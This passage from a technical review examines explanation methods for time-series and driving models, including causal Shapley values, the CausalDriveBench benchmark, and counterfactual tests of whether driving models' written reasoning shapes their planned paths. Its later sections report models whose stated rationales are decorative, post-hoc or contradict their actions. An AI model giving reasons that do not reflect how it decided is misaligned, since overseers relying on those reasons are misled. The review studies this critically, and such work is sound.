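The gate gave 65% to 87% of the weight to the thermal side, with a mean of 76%. Kang also trained versions of the monitor with different inputs and types of fusion:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 93.08% |
| Late fusion (average of two separate predictions) | 91.88% |
| Fusion by joining the features, without attention | 91.01% |
| Fusion with cross-attention and the gate | 84.79% |
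| Thermal images only | 28.79% |

Kang concludes that the model scored lower because it relied too much on its weaker input. An "ideal" thermal weight, calculated from the two single-input scores, would be about 24% (28.79 / (28.79 + 93.08)).

The gate would have proved very little without the table. A weight of 76% on the thermal camera would look sensible if the camera were the better source, but the gate does not show whether it is. It also does not show how large the two vectors are or what the final layer does with them.

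The gate may not even show which sensor got the weight. Before the gate, the model applies cross-attention. In the printed formulas, the thermal vector supplies only the query for $c'_t$, while the keys and values come from the sensors. Each side is also a single vector by this point, so there is only one element to attend to, and its weight is always 1. If the formulas are accurate, the "thermal" vector $c'_t$ contains only sensor information, and $c'_s$ contains only thermal information. The gate would then be assigning 76% to the sensors, almost exactly the ideal share of 76% that Kang's calculation implies for them. The actual program may differ, for instance by including a skip connection, which would make both vectors mixtures. Either way, we can't read the gate's weight as the thermal camera's share.

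The comparison of versions is stronger evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Kang's. Two other fusion models also used the thermal images and lost only one or two points, so most of the loss came with the cross-attention and the gate. It is unknown whether the gate's setting caused it. The scores also need some caution, because the sensors-only figure comes from a single training run, while the gated-fusion figure is an average of five. Kang also shuffled the samples before splitting them into training and validation sets. If neighbouring seconds from the same bearing ended up in both sets, a model could score well by recognising the recording.

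The monitor's attention weights over time rise from 0.0496 at the first of the 20 steps to 0.0508 at the last, and Kang reads this as a focus on recent observations. But the last step gets only 2.4% more weight than the first, and equal weights would be 0.05 each. The underlying LSTM also processes the series in both directions, so every state can contain information from the whole 20 seconds. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, retraining the model with all the weights fixed at 0.05, would show whether the learned weights improve its predictions.

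Kang could test the explanation based on the gate in a similar way, by retraining the fusion model with the gate fixed at several settings and checking whether F1 recovers at any of them. Overwriting the gate in the trained model would be quicker, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would apply, because the other layers learned to work with the original setting. To find out whether the trained model depends on the thermal camera at all, an engineer could leave the gate alone, replace each thermal image with one from a bearing in a different state, and count how many predictions change.

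## What do causal graphs add?

Replacing thermal images shows whether a bearing monitor depends on its camera, but not why the bearing is hot. A causal graph can seem to explain both, but researchers use the name for at least three different things:

| Graph | What an arrow from A to B means | How to test the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Process graph | changing quantity A in the world changes quantity B | change A on the machine and measure B |
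| Model graph | changing input A alone changes the model's output B | edit A in the data and rerun the model |
| Scene graph | removing object A changes how car B moves | drive the same scene without A |

Suppose wear makes a bearing both vibrate and heat up, and the monitor uses only the temperature. The process graph has arrows from wear to vibration and from wear to temperature, while the model graph has a single arrow from temperature to the fault score. Both graphs are correct, but an engineer who took the process graph as an explanation of the monitor would wrongly expect a broken accelerometer to affect the alarm. Someone who took the model graph as an explanation of the bearing might try to prevent the failure by cooling the housing, which wouldn't reduce the wear.

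The model dependency graph discussed earlier is a model graph that counts only changes found in realistic data.

### Learning a process graph from recordings

An engineer who knows the machine can draw its process graph, or an algorithm can search for one in recorded data. A Granger test, for example, compares two forecasts of a quantity, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of a second quantity. If the second quantity improves the forecast by more than chance would, the algorithm adds an arrow from the second quantity to the first.

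PCMCI+ tests many variables together. It first narrows down which earlier readings could cause each variable, then checks whether two readings are still related when it holds the other likely causes fixed. DYNOTEARS instead fits linear equations in which each variable depends on earlier rows of the table and on other variables in the same row. It penalises extra arrows and forbids loops within a row.

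Granger tests, PCMCI+ and DYNOTEARS can all draw false arrows when a common cause is missing from the data. For example, wear raises both vibration and temperature, but nobody measures it directly. Vibration usually rises first, so past vibration helps to forecast temperature, and a Granger test would draw an arrow from vibration to temperature even if vibration caused no heating. PCMCI+ and DYNOTEARS can't correct for unmeasured wear either.

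Slow sampling causes a different problem. In a table with one row per hour, a drug given at 2:05 p.m. and the rise in blood pressure that follows by 2:10 appear in the same row. A Granger test that uses only earlier rows can miss the link. PCMCI+ can find it but may not determine the arrow's direction. DYNOTEARS chooses a direction, but with two variables and no information from earlier rows, its squared-error rule favours an arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. Converting blood pressure from mmHg to kPa could then reverse the arrow.

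Delays in laboratory testing can make events appear in the wrong order. If a patient's lactate rises at 1 p.m. but is first tested at 3 p.m., the rise will seem to follow a drop in blood pressure at 2 p.m.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that such discovery methods vary widely in performance, and that developers very rarely know the full causal model behind their data. They therefore designed an attribution method that can use whatever part of the graph is known.

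### Three ways to credit a chain

Suppose reading 1 is a drug dose and reading 2 is the blood pressure it produces, both measured as differences from their averages. On average, reading 2 equals reading 1. The model outputs reading 2 and does not use reading 1. Both readings are now 1, so an explanation has a credit of 1 to divide between them.

Marginal Shapley values give all of it to reading 2. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value of a coalition to

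$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the quantities in $S$ to their actual values in the world and lets their effects follow. This changes only one of the four coalitions:

| Readings set to their actual values | Marginal $v(S)$ | Causal $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| reading 1 | 0 | 1 |
| reading 2 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The causal version gives the two readings ½ each, the same as duplicate sensors get. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so reading 1 always comes first and gets all the credit.

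| Shapley values | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | Which entries in the table does the model use? |
| Causal | ½ | ½ | How does the output change as someone sets each quantity in the world, averaged over all orders? |
| Asymmetric | 1 | 0 | What does each reading add once its causes are known? |

Conditional replacement also gives ½ and ½ here, but it ignores the direction of the arrow. If reading 2 caused reading 1, setting reading 1 would not affect reading 2, so the causal values would be 0 and 1, while the conditional values would stay at ½ each. The two methods also differ for the radar and camera that always agree. Conditional replacement gave each sensor 3, but the causal values are 6 for the radar and 0 for the camera, because the obstacle causes both readings and changing the camera's reading doesn't change the radar's.

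Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days. Causal values also credited the season, since 13 °C is cool for October in Washington and warm for December. Similarly, low blood pressure is more alarming in a patient already receiving a large dose of a drug to raise it, but marginal values would credit the pressure equally with or without the drug.

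The earlier dispute over crediting inputs that the model doesn't use also applies to causal values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls it the "indirect influence" debate. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging and causal reasoning, but only on the assumption that the features can be changed independently. A patient's dose and blood pressure can't be, even though their entries in a table can.

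Heskes and colleagues offer a partial solution by splitting each causal value into a direct and an indirect part. In the example, the ½ for reading 1 is entirely indirect, so an engineer can see that the model doesn't use the dose. Without this split, a causal value combines facts about the model with assumptions about the world. Their case for causal values is also mainly about plausibility. They argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal, and they leave testing whether the values help anyone to future user studies.

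The user has to supply the assumptions. In the *shapr* (2025) software, the user specifies the causal order and, for causal values, which groups of variables have a hidden common cause. A mistake in either can give a wrong score even if the software runs the model perfectly. Frye and colleagues therefore want an expert to verify the causal information first.

### Time gives an order, but not a cause

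With time series, part of the causal order seems to be known already, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. Frye and colleagues tested this with a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole second. Asymmetric Shapley values, computed by adding the steps in time order, fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps.

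The first steps get the credit because they are added first and the later steps add little new information. If the steps were added in reverse, the last 25 would presumably get most of it. Each recording is an arbitrary second from a longer period of brain activity, so its first steps are not special, and the result doesn't mean that the network relies mainly on them. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the ordinary values used marginal replacement and the asymmetric ones used conditional replacement.

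Frye and colleagues also trained separate networks on the first part of each recording, with a different cut-off for each network. The networks' accuracy closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values. The values therefore seem to measure how much of a recording is needed for a given accuracy, which would help someone design a faster alarm. They are less useful for finding out which readings the existing network used.

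The chosen order can also change asymmetric Shapley values when the inputs have no causal link. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent inputs is on. An alarm that sounds when exactly one of two valves is open would work the same way. If each valve is open half the time, the average output is ½, and ordinary Shapley values give each valve ¼ when the alarm sounds. If someone places valve 1 before valve 2 in the causal order, the asymmetric values are 0 for valve 1 and ½ for valve 2, although neither valve affects the other.

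### Putting a graph into the model

Wang, Cheng and Suo (2025), in *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series*, use a learned process graph to restrict what a model can use. Their model, EXCAP, has three main stages:

1. A separate attention network scores the time steps, and EXCAP cuts the series where the scores change sharply.
2. An encoder converts each segment into learned features.
3. Each output has its own decoder, which receives only the variables that the graph lists as causes of that output.

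An algorithm called CUTS learns the graph beforehand, and the graph then stays fixed. If the restriction works, every variable it blocks is also absent from the model graph, so that part of the explanation is faithful by construction. But the published design may not fully enforce the restriction. The attention network reads all the variables, so a blocked variable could still move the cuts between segments. In one formula, the encoder also seems to merge all the variables in a segment before the restriction applies. An engineer could test this by changing a blocked variable and checking whether the output changes.

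Wang and colleagues report that EXCAP beats other methods in both predictive accuracy and interpretability on classification and forecasting benchmarks. Good accuracy suggests that the restriction keeps enough useful variables, but not that the graph's arrows are causal. A correct process graph could even make a monitor worse. For example, wear causes both a bearing's vibration and its eventual failure. Because vibration doesn't cause the failure, a decoder limited to true causes would lose the vibration sensor, which is the most useful one.

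*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) presents an algorithm that turns a finished process graph into a tree of short sentences. The algorithm compares each quantity with a reference such as the population average. Suppose blood pressure and drug dose are both below average, and the graph shows that a higher dose raises the pressure. The explanation is then that the pressure is low because the dose is low. If the dose is instead above average, the explanation is that the pressure is low although the dose is high. The algorithm then looks for causes of the dose, and continues back through earlier time steps to a chosen depth.

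They demonstrate the algorithm on a two-dimensional game and on 10,000 synthetic records in which age and diet affect health, and health affects mobility. The researchers wrote the rules that generate these records, so they knew the correct graph, but a hospital usually doesn't. If a patient's pressure is low because of blood loss, which isn't in the graph, the explanation will still give a below-average dose as the cause. Even a correct explanation would be about the patient's condition, not about why an alarm model gave a high risk score.

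### Which objects affect the car?

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, use scene graphs to test driving models. They took moments from nuScenes and divided the visible objects into three groups:

- An active object affects the car's motion. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different. A green light that the car is driving through is an example.
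- A dormant object has no effect now but could have one after a single realistic change within half a second. An example is a pedestrian at the kerb who is about to step into the road.
- A distractor is visible but neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked well out of the way.

Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, drafted the graphs from camera images, maps and the positions of other road users. Human reviewers checked all 3,189 drafts and edited 46% of them. Most edits changed an object's status, usually from a cause to a distractor, so machine-drafted graphs shouldn't be used without review.

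The final labels appear fairly consistent. When two annotators independently labelled 50 samples, their agreement on the three groups was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was lower for dormant objects (0.63), where annotators have to guess what a person will do next. In a separate audit, an annotator who couldn't see the official answers disagreed with three of 365.

But agreement between annotators doesn't test whether an arrow is correct, because nobody could remove the pedestrian and drive the scene again. Some labels also follow fixed rules. One rule makes every vehicle behind the car a distractor, although a truck approaching fast from behind can be a reason to brake gently. Most importantly, a human drove the car in these recordings. The scene graph describes why that car moved as it did, and a driving model could plan the same path for other reasons.

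### How 13 models did

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 815 moments, and 1,000 reference trajectories that show how the car might have moved if something had been different. The questions range from identifying what affects the car to predicting what it would have done if a green light had been red. About 47% of the questions concern distractors, 33% active objects and 20% dormant ones. Five in six are yes-or-no questions.

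Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) and three general-purpose models that read images and text. A driving VLA reads camera images, writes text and outputs a planned path for the car. The best model was Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, which answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%, and four of the VLAs scored below that.

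A model can score below chance for reasons other than misunderstanding causes. Unreadable answers were counted as wrong, and a tendency to favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the question can also have a large effect. One type of question asks whether removing a distractor would change the car's motion, and the correct answer is always no. OmniDrive got 8.9% of these right and ImpromptuVLA 93.0%, while a program that always answered "no" would get 100%. Some questions come in pairs with the same wording, one about an active object and one about a distractor. Counting how often a model gets both right would be a better test.

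Training for driving may have weakened the models' answers. OpenREAD scored 2.3 percentage points below the general-purpose model it is built on, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training explain the difference, but they compared only three reward designs and didn't retrain any model to check.

### Right answers and wrong paths

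Each model also had to plan a path, first for the recorded scene and then for the same scene with a change described in the question. The errors below are average distances from the recorded path or, for changed scenes, from the reference trajectory. The changed-scene errors cover the 209 trajectories for questions about what would happen next. The last column also includes the 791 for questions about what would have happened in the past.

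| Model | Correct answers | Error, recorded scene | Error, changed scene | Path stayed nearly the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m | 23.0% |
| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 98.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 42.0% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 17.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 34.0% |

Of the 13 models, UniDrive-VLA was the best at matching the recorded path but only seventh at answering questions. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and path error in the recorded scene was −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are unrelated, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

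In the changed scenes, models that answered questions better tended to plan worse paths. We calculate from the published results that the correlation between answer quality and path error is about 0.3 for questions about the future and 0.7 for questions about the past. This may be because the general-purpose models answer well but were not trained to plan paths. A more informative comparison would check, within each model, whether it plans better paths when it answers correctly.

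The changed scenes have a more basic problem, because only the text changes. If the question says the light is red, the camera images still show it as green. A car that relies on its cameras instead of a false sentence is doing what its passengers would want, so an unchanged path doesn't show that the model would ignore a real red light. Editing the light in the images would test that directly.

The reference trajectories are also constructed. Claude Opus 4.6 chose their points with the help of software that checked for collisions, lane position and sudden movements, and another program smoothed the result. A final audit rejected 177 of 1,177 candidates for collisions or for leaving the drivable area. Passing the audit shows that a path is physically possible, but not that it is the only good response. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that has to slow for a red light may be safe braking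 at either 2 m/s² or 3 m/s², but over three seconds the two paths differ by 1.9 m on average. That is almost as large as WiseAD's error of 1.97 m, the lowest of any model in the changed scenes. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what the human driver would have done.

### Five false reasons for one green light

In a smaller experiment, Chembu and colleagues tested whether the text a model writes before planning a path affects that path. They used four of the models and one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five false versions, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. They also hid the camera images, the car's past movement or both.

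None of the five versions noticeably changed any model's path when the images were visible. Alpamayo-1.5's path still didn't noticeably change when the images and past movement were both hidden. OpenREAD's paths began to differ when the images were hidden, and differed more when the past movement was hidden too. OpenREAD can therefore use the text, but the camera images seem to override it. The two general-purpose models produced meaningless paths once the images were hidden, so those results are weak evidence of how they use the text in normal driving.

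Chembu and colleagues call the two driving VLAs' reasoning "functionally decorative." The evidence supports that description for Alpamayo-1.5 in this scene. But they judged the paths by eye from plots, and a single scene can't show how often the text matters. A clear green light may also be where a model needs its written reasoning least.

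## Do written rationales describe how the model decided?

Written rationales are the easiest of the four families of explanation to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. Chembu and colleagues found that false reasons didn't noticeably change a model's path while it had a view of the road, but they judged this by eye in a single scene. Two other studies from 2026 edited the text many times and measured how far the path moved. Some models do respond to the meaning of their text, but their paths don't always match it.

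### Where the text comes from

What a rationale can show depends on its place in the system:

| Origin of the text | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it first and uses it to plan | AutoVLA, Alpamayo-1.5 | the model may plan from the images and hardly use the text |
| The model writes it alongside the action | OmniDrive | the text cannot affect the action |
| Another model writes it from attribution scores | a report based on a heat map | the text repeats any errors in the scores and may add claims of its own |

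Text written alongside the action can still be accurate. If both branches of the model detect the same pedestrian, the text may correctly mention the pedestrian, but changing the text would not change the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, warns that such text can be a rationalisation after the fact.

Even when the planner uses the text, the text leaves much of the path unspecified. "Pass the truck on the left" doesn't include how much room to leave, so the planner also needs the images and may end up using only them.

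### Editing the text and leaving the scene alone

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving VLAs. AutoVLA writes its text and its path as one continuous sequence. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 write one sentence, which then conditions a separate planner. ORION answers several questions about the scene and passes a compressed summary to its planner. The tests used 799 real driving scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

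For each scene, the researchers kept the images, the car's past movement and the driving instructions fixed. They replaced the model's own text with an edited version and had the model plan again. They used five edits:

- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with full stops and line breaks of the same length.
- Swap inserts a decision from another scene, such as accelerating to follow a car when the original text called for slowing down for speed bumps.
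- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, so that a nudge to the left around a truck becomes a nudge to the right.
- Negate reverses the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the road is clear.

A model may also react to a harmless change of wording. The researchers therefore measured the effect of a paraphrase in the same scene and subtracted it:

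$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned with the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If adding a mistake to the text moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 m.

To judge whether such an effect is large, the experiment also measured how far the path moved when the camera images were blanked. For Alpamayo-1.5 it moved 3.28 m, so a 0.64 m effect from the text is 19.5% as large.

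### Missing text or changed meaning

We can convert all the published distances to this scale:

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
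| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. Across the two models, the average effect was 15.65% when the text was deleted or replaced with filler, and 3.26% for the three edits that changed its meaning. They conclude that for these models, the presence of text matters more than its content.

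That conclusion needs some caution. A string of full stops is unlike anything the model would write, so part of the reaction may be to an unfamiliar input. Deletion tests on sensor readings have the same problem. The edits that changed the meaning also altered only part of the text. For ORION, they changed the justification but not the recommended action before it, so the edited text could recommend braking and then give reasons to accelerate. AutoVLA also did react to mistakes, about 40% as much as to deletion.

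Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the opposite pattern. All three changes in meaning moved its path, by up to 19.46% of the camera effect, but deleting the text had almost the same effect as paraphrasing it. False text can therefore mislead the planner, but the planner seems to depend little on the true text. This may be because the images carry the same information, in which case deleting the text can't show whether the planner was using it.

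Blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, however, because it removes the road, the traffic and the signals, so almost any other change will look small beside it. A fairer comparison would be a realistic change to the images, such as hiding the truck that the text mentions. The mistake edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 m on average and its endpoint by 2.09 m. A two-metre shift matters much more if the car moves sideways than if it only stops a little earlier.

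A small change in the model's output when it is given false text is also hard to interpret, because a safe model should rely on its cameras over a false sentence. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that never uses its text from one that uses it only when the text agrees with the images.

### Left in the text, right on the road

The distance $D$ measures how far the path moved but not whether it moved as the text described. Manalu and colleagues checked this separately on unedited text. For scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right, they checked on which side the model's planned path ended.

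| Model and scenes | Text and path agree | Share | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text usually described the path correctly, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text affected the path but predicted which side the path would take no better than chance. So the accuracy of a model's text does not show whether the text influenced the action.

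AutoVLA's text can match the path without affecting it, because both may result from the driving instruction the model also receives. An instruction to turn left would probably produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left. The 7-metre gap suggests that many of these moves were turns.

The result for the Alpamayo models is less certain, because their text often describes a "nudge", a small sideways move around an obstacle, which the path's endpoint may not show. A car that nudges left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. The road's shape can also hide the move. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that follows its lane for 50 m ends about 2.5 m to the right of its original heading. If it also nudges half a metre to the left, it still ends about 2 m to the right, and the test would count the text as wrong.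 Measuring the car's distance from the lane centre as it passes the obstacle would be a better test.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that the text had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck. The model then wrote new text and planned a new path. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, while its path stayed about the same. They found these cases by inspection, so the study shows that such mismatches occur but not how often.

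### Small changes that add up

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran a similar test on ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA. As a control, they first reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. They also measured whether a path became longer or shorter, to check whether the car sped up or braked as the text described.

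ORION's text agreed well with its planned speed, in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the scene and distance. But the meaning of the text wasn't what moved the path. The researchers took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it on an empty road, where it usually shortened the planned path. They then tried meaningless versions:

| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter path | Average change in distance after 3 seconds |
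|---|---|---|
| Text that ORION wrote before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The shuffled version shows that ORION was reacting to particular words. Anyone who tested only the original text would have concluded that it follows its reasoning.

Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. Over the next two seconds, text about a pedestrian shortened the planned path by 0.35 m on average, text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 m, and a call to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effects of text about obstacles accumulated as the simulated car drove. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car was 20.1 m further back when the model kept receiving text about a stopped car than when it didn't. The call to accelerate had no clear effect over the same period.

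Chembu and colleagues may have seen no effect in Alpamayo-1.5 because a difference of 0.39 m over two seconds would be hard to see in a plot of a single path. Their scene also had a clear green light, and Nguyen and colleagues report that the text has less influence when the visual evidence is strong.

The simulator probably exaggerates the effect. The Alpamayo models learned from real recordings, so the simulated images are unfamiliar and may make them rely more on their text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits.

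Both studies found that Alpamayo-R1 responds less to meaning than Alpamayo-1.5 does. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in this final training, but Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data. Reinforcement learning is therefore a likely cause, but neither study isolates its effect.

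### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning functional if it improves the action and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Text could help a model plan better paths and still give the wrong reasons for them.

The researchers compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when an annotator found the written explanation unchanged or worse, so better driving is not evidence that the explanations improved.

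They then trained a planner to write more consistent text. Its output has four steps: a description of the scene, a justification, a decision such as "yield", and a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

1. Does the description fit the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
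5. Does the path fit the justification?

The planner's reward combined an accurate path, good scores from Pinocchio and the correct output format. The researchers tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training it on scenes from the United States. An output counts as consistent only if all five links hold:

| Main training reward | Consistent outputs | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
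| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Training with Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points over training for accurate paths alone, but path error was about 4% higher. Consistency was only 4 points higher than for the planner trained on expert reasoning, and that planner did better on the links from the images to the description and from the description to the justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio and judged the final results. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a closer match to Gemini's judgments, although Gemini's labels matched those of most human annotators in 87% to 95% of the cases they checked.

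Foutter and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model could write an account that matches its path but compute the path separately. Their claim that consistency is necessary relies on a very strict definition of faithfulness, under which each step may use only the step before it. The path would then depend only on a decision such as "yield and keep the lane". That decision doesn't give enough detail to steer round a bend, so a usable planner must also use the images, which the definition doesn't allow.

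The researchers also tested responses to rare dangers by adding fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner gave a suitable response, correctly tied to its reasoning, in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. Their planner's path was suitable in 21 scenes but its text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the planner responded suitably to the danger without giving a suitable reason.

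*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to improve the training text. A rule-based planner produces a path and a record of the rules, safety checks and scores that led to it, and a program turns this record into text. A VLA then learns to produce both the text and the path. The training text faithfully describes how the planner chose its path, but the VLA's text may not describe how the VLA chose its own, because the VLA could learn to predict the text and the path separately. It would therefore need the same tests as the other models.

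### Text about wearable sensors

Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to improve text about wearable sensors. Their model identifies activities such as walking upstairs and explains its answer. They train it in four steps:

1. A separate classifier learns to recognise the activities.
2. SHAP and Integrated Gradients score that classifier's input cells, and the system combines the two sets of scores.
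3. A large language model, the "teacher", receives the highest-scoring sensors and time periods and writes a structured explanation. It links each conclusion to the observations behind it, for example from repeated arm acceleration to rhythmic arm swings to walking.
4. A smaller language model, the "student", learns to produce the activity and the explanation from the sensor data.

In use, only the student and its sensor encoder run, without computing attributions. The text is therefore only indirectly connected to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which were applied to a separate classifier during training. On the MHEALTH dataset, that classifier identified 72.1% of the activities correctly and TRACE-TS identified 98.2%, so the two models gave different answers for at least 26% of the test recordings. In those cases, even a perfect explanation of the classifier could not explain the student's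 answers.

The reasoning is clearly useful in its structured form. Across seven datasets, the student's accuracy averaged 84.4% when it learned the structured reasoning, compared with 79.0% when it learned only the activity labels and 63.9% when it learned the same reasoning as ordinary paragraphs. It is less clear how much the attribution scores contribute. Training with randomly shuffled scores gave 82.2%, slightly more than the 81.6% with Integrated Gradients alone.

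Five raters also compared explanations from the full system with those from a version trained without attribution, without knowing which was which. They preferred the full system's text in 82.4% of judgments. This is good evidence that the text is more convincing, but it doesn't show that the text describes how the model decided. Nor does it show that the attribution scores were correct, because naming particular sensors and times may be enough to make a text more convincing. Comparing the full system's text with text from the version trained on shuffled scores would test this.

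In another evaluation, experts gave the text an average of 4.15 out of 5 for how well it matched the recording. This rating also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a text may correctly report rhythmic arm movement while the model identifies walking from the ankle sensor. A more direct test would be to replace an observation in the student's explanation and check whether the student's answer changes.

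### Text written from a heat map

In *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, Francis and Darr (2025) generate text after the prediction. They multiply a heat map from a convolutional network by an attention rollout map from a transformer and select the regions with the highest scores. A template or a language model then turns these regions into a sentence. One template describes a variable as "elevated" between two times and adds a possible diagnosis.

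The heat map shows only where the important readings are, not whether their height or rhythm mattered or what disease they indicate. According to one example sentence, a raised part of an ECG suggests reduced blood flow to the heart muscle. The text added that diagnosis. The classifier has no output for it, because the ECG dataset only has labels for normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm disorders and noise.

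Francis and Darr tested the heat map by masking its top 20%, which reduced ECG accuracy by 41.3%, compared with 28.5% for the convolutional network's map alone. But this doesn't test the words "elevated" or "suggests" in the written rationale, because a sentence could point to the correct two seconds and be wrong about why they matter.

### Comparing one text with another

Francis and Darr also evaluated a report on household energy data by its overlap with a reference text. The report scored 0.586 on BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, and 0.650 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Neither score uses the model's inputs, predictions or internal workings.

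A sentence can score high even when it means the opposite of the reference. If the reference is "risk is high because blood pressure fell after 3 p.m.", changing "fell" to "rose" gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.90. The paraphrase "A drop in blood pressure after 3 p.m. raised the risk" scores only 0.48.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this weakness by rewording their reference explanations without changing the meaning, then making a second version that kept most of the original wording but cited the wrong sensors and supporting observations. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, fell by 0.56 points for the reworded version and 0.49 for the version with false evidence. METEOR, another overlap score, fell by 4.63 and 6.08 points respectively.

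Rastogi and colleagues' own measure uses a language model to match each observation and conclusion with those in the reference explanation. With false evidence, agreement on the overall conclusion fell from 76.1% to 4.1%. But the score for individual observations, which should require the same sensor, rose slightly from 21.5% to 22.7%. They say the measure can't verify faithfulness because the teacher also wrote the reference explanations.

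## What can these explanations contribute to a safety decision?

An explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. An engineer can investigate an odd heat map and discard it if it turns out to be wrong. A nurse or a driver in an emergency has no time to check, so an explanation shown to them has to be right much more often.

### Finding faults before a system goes into use

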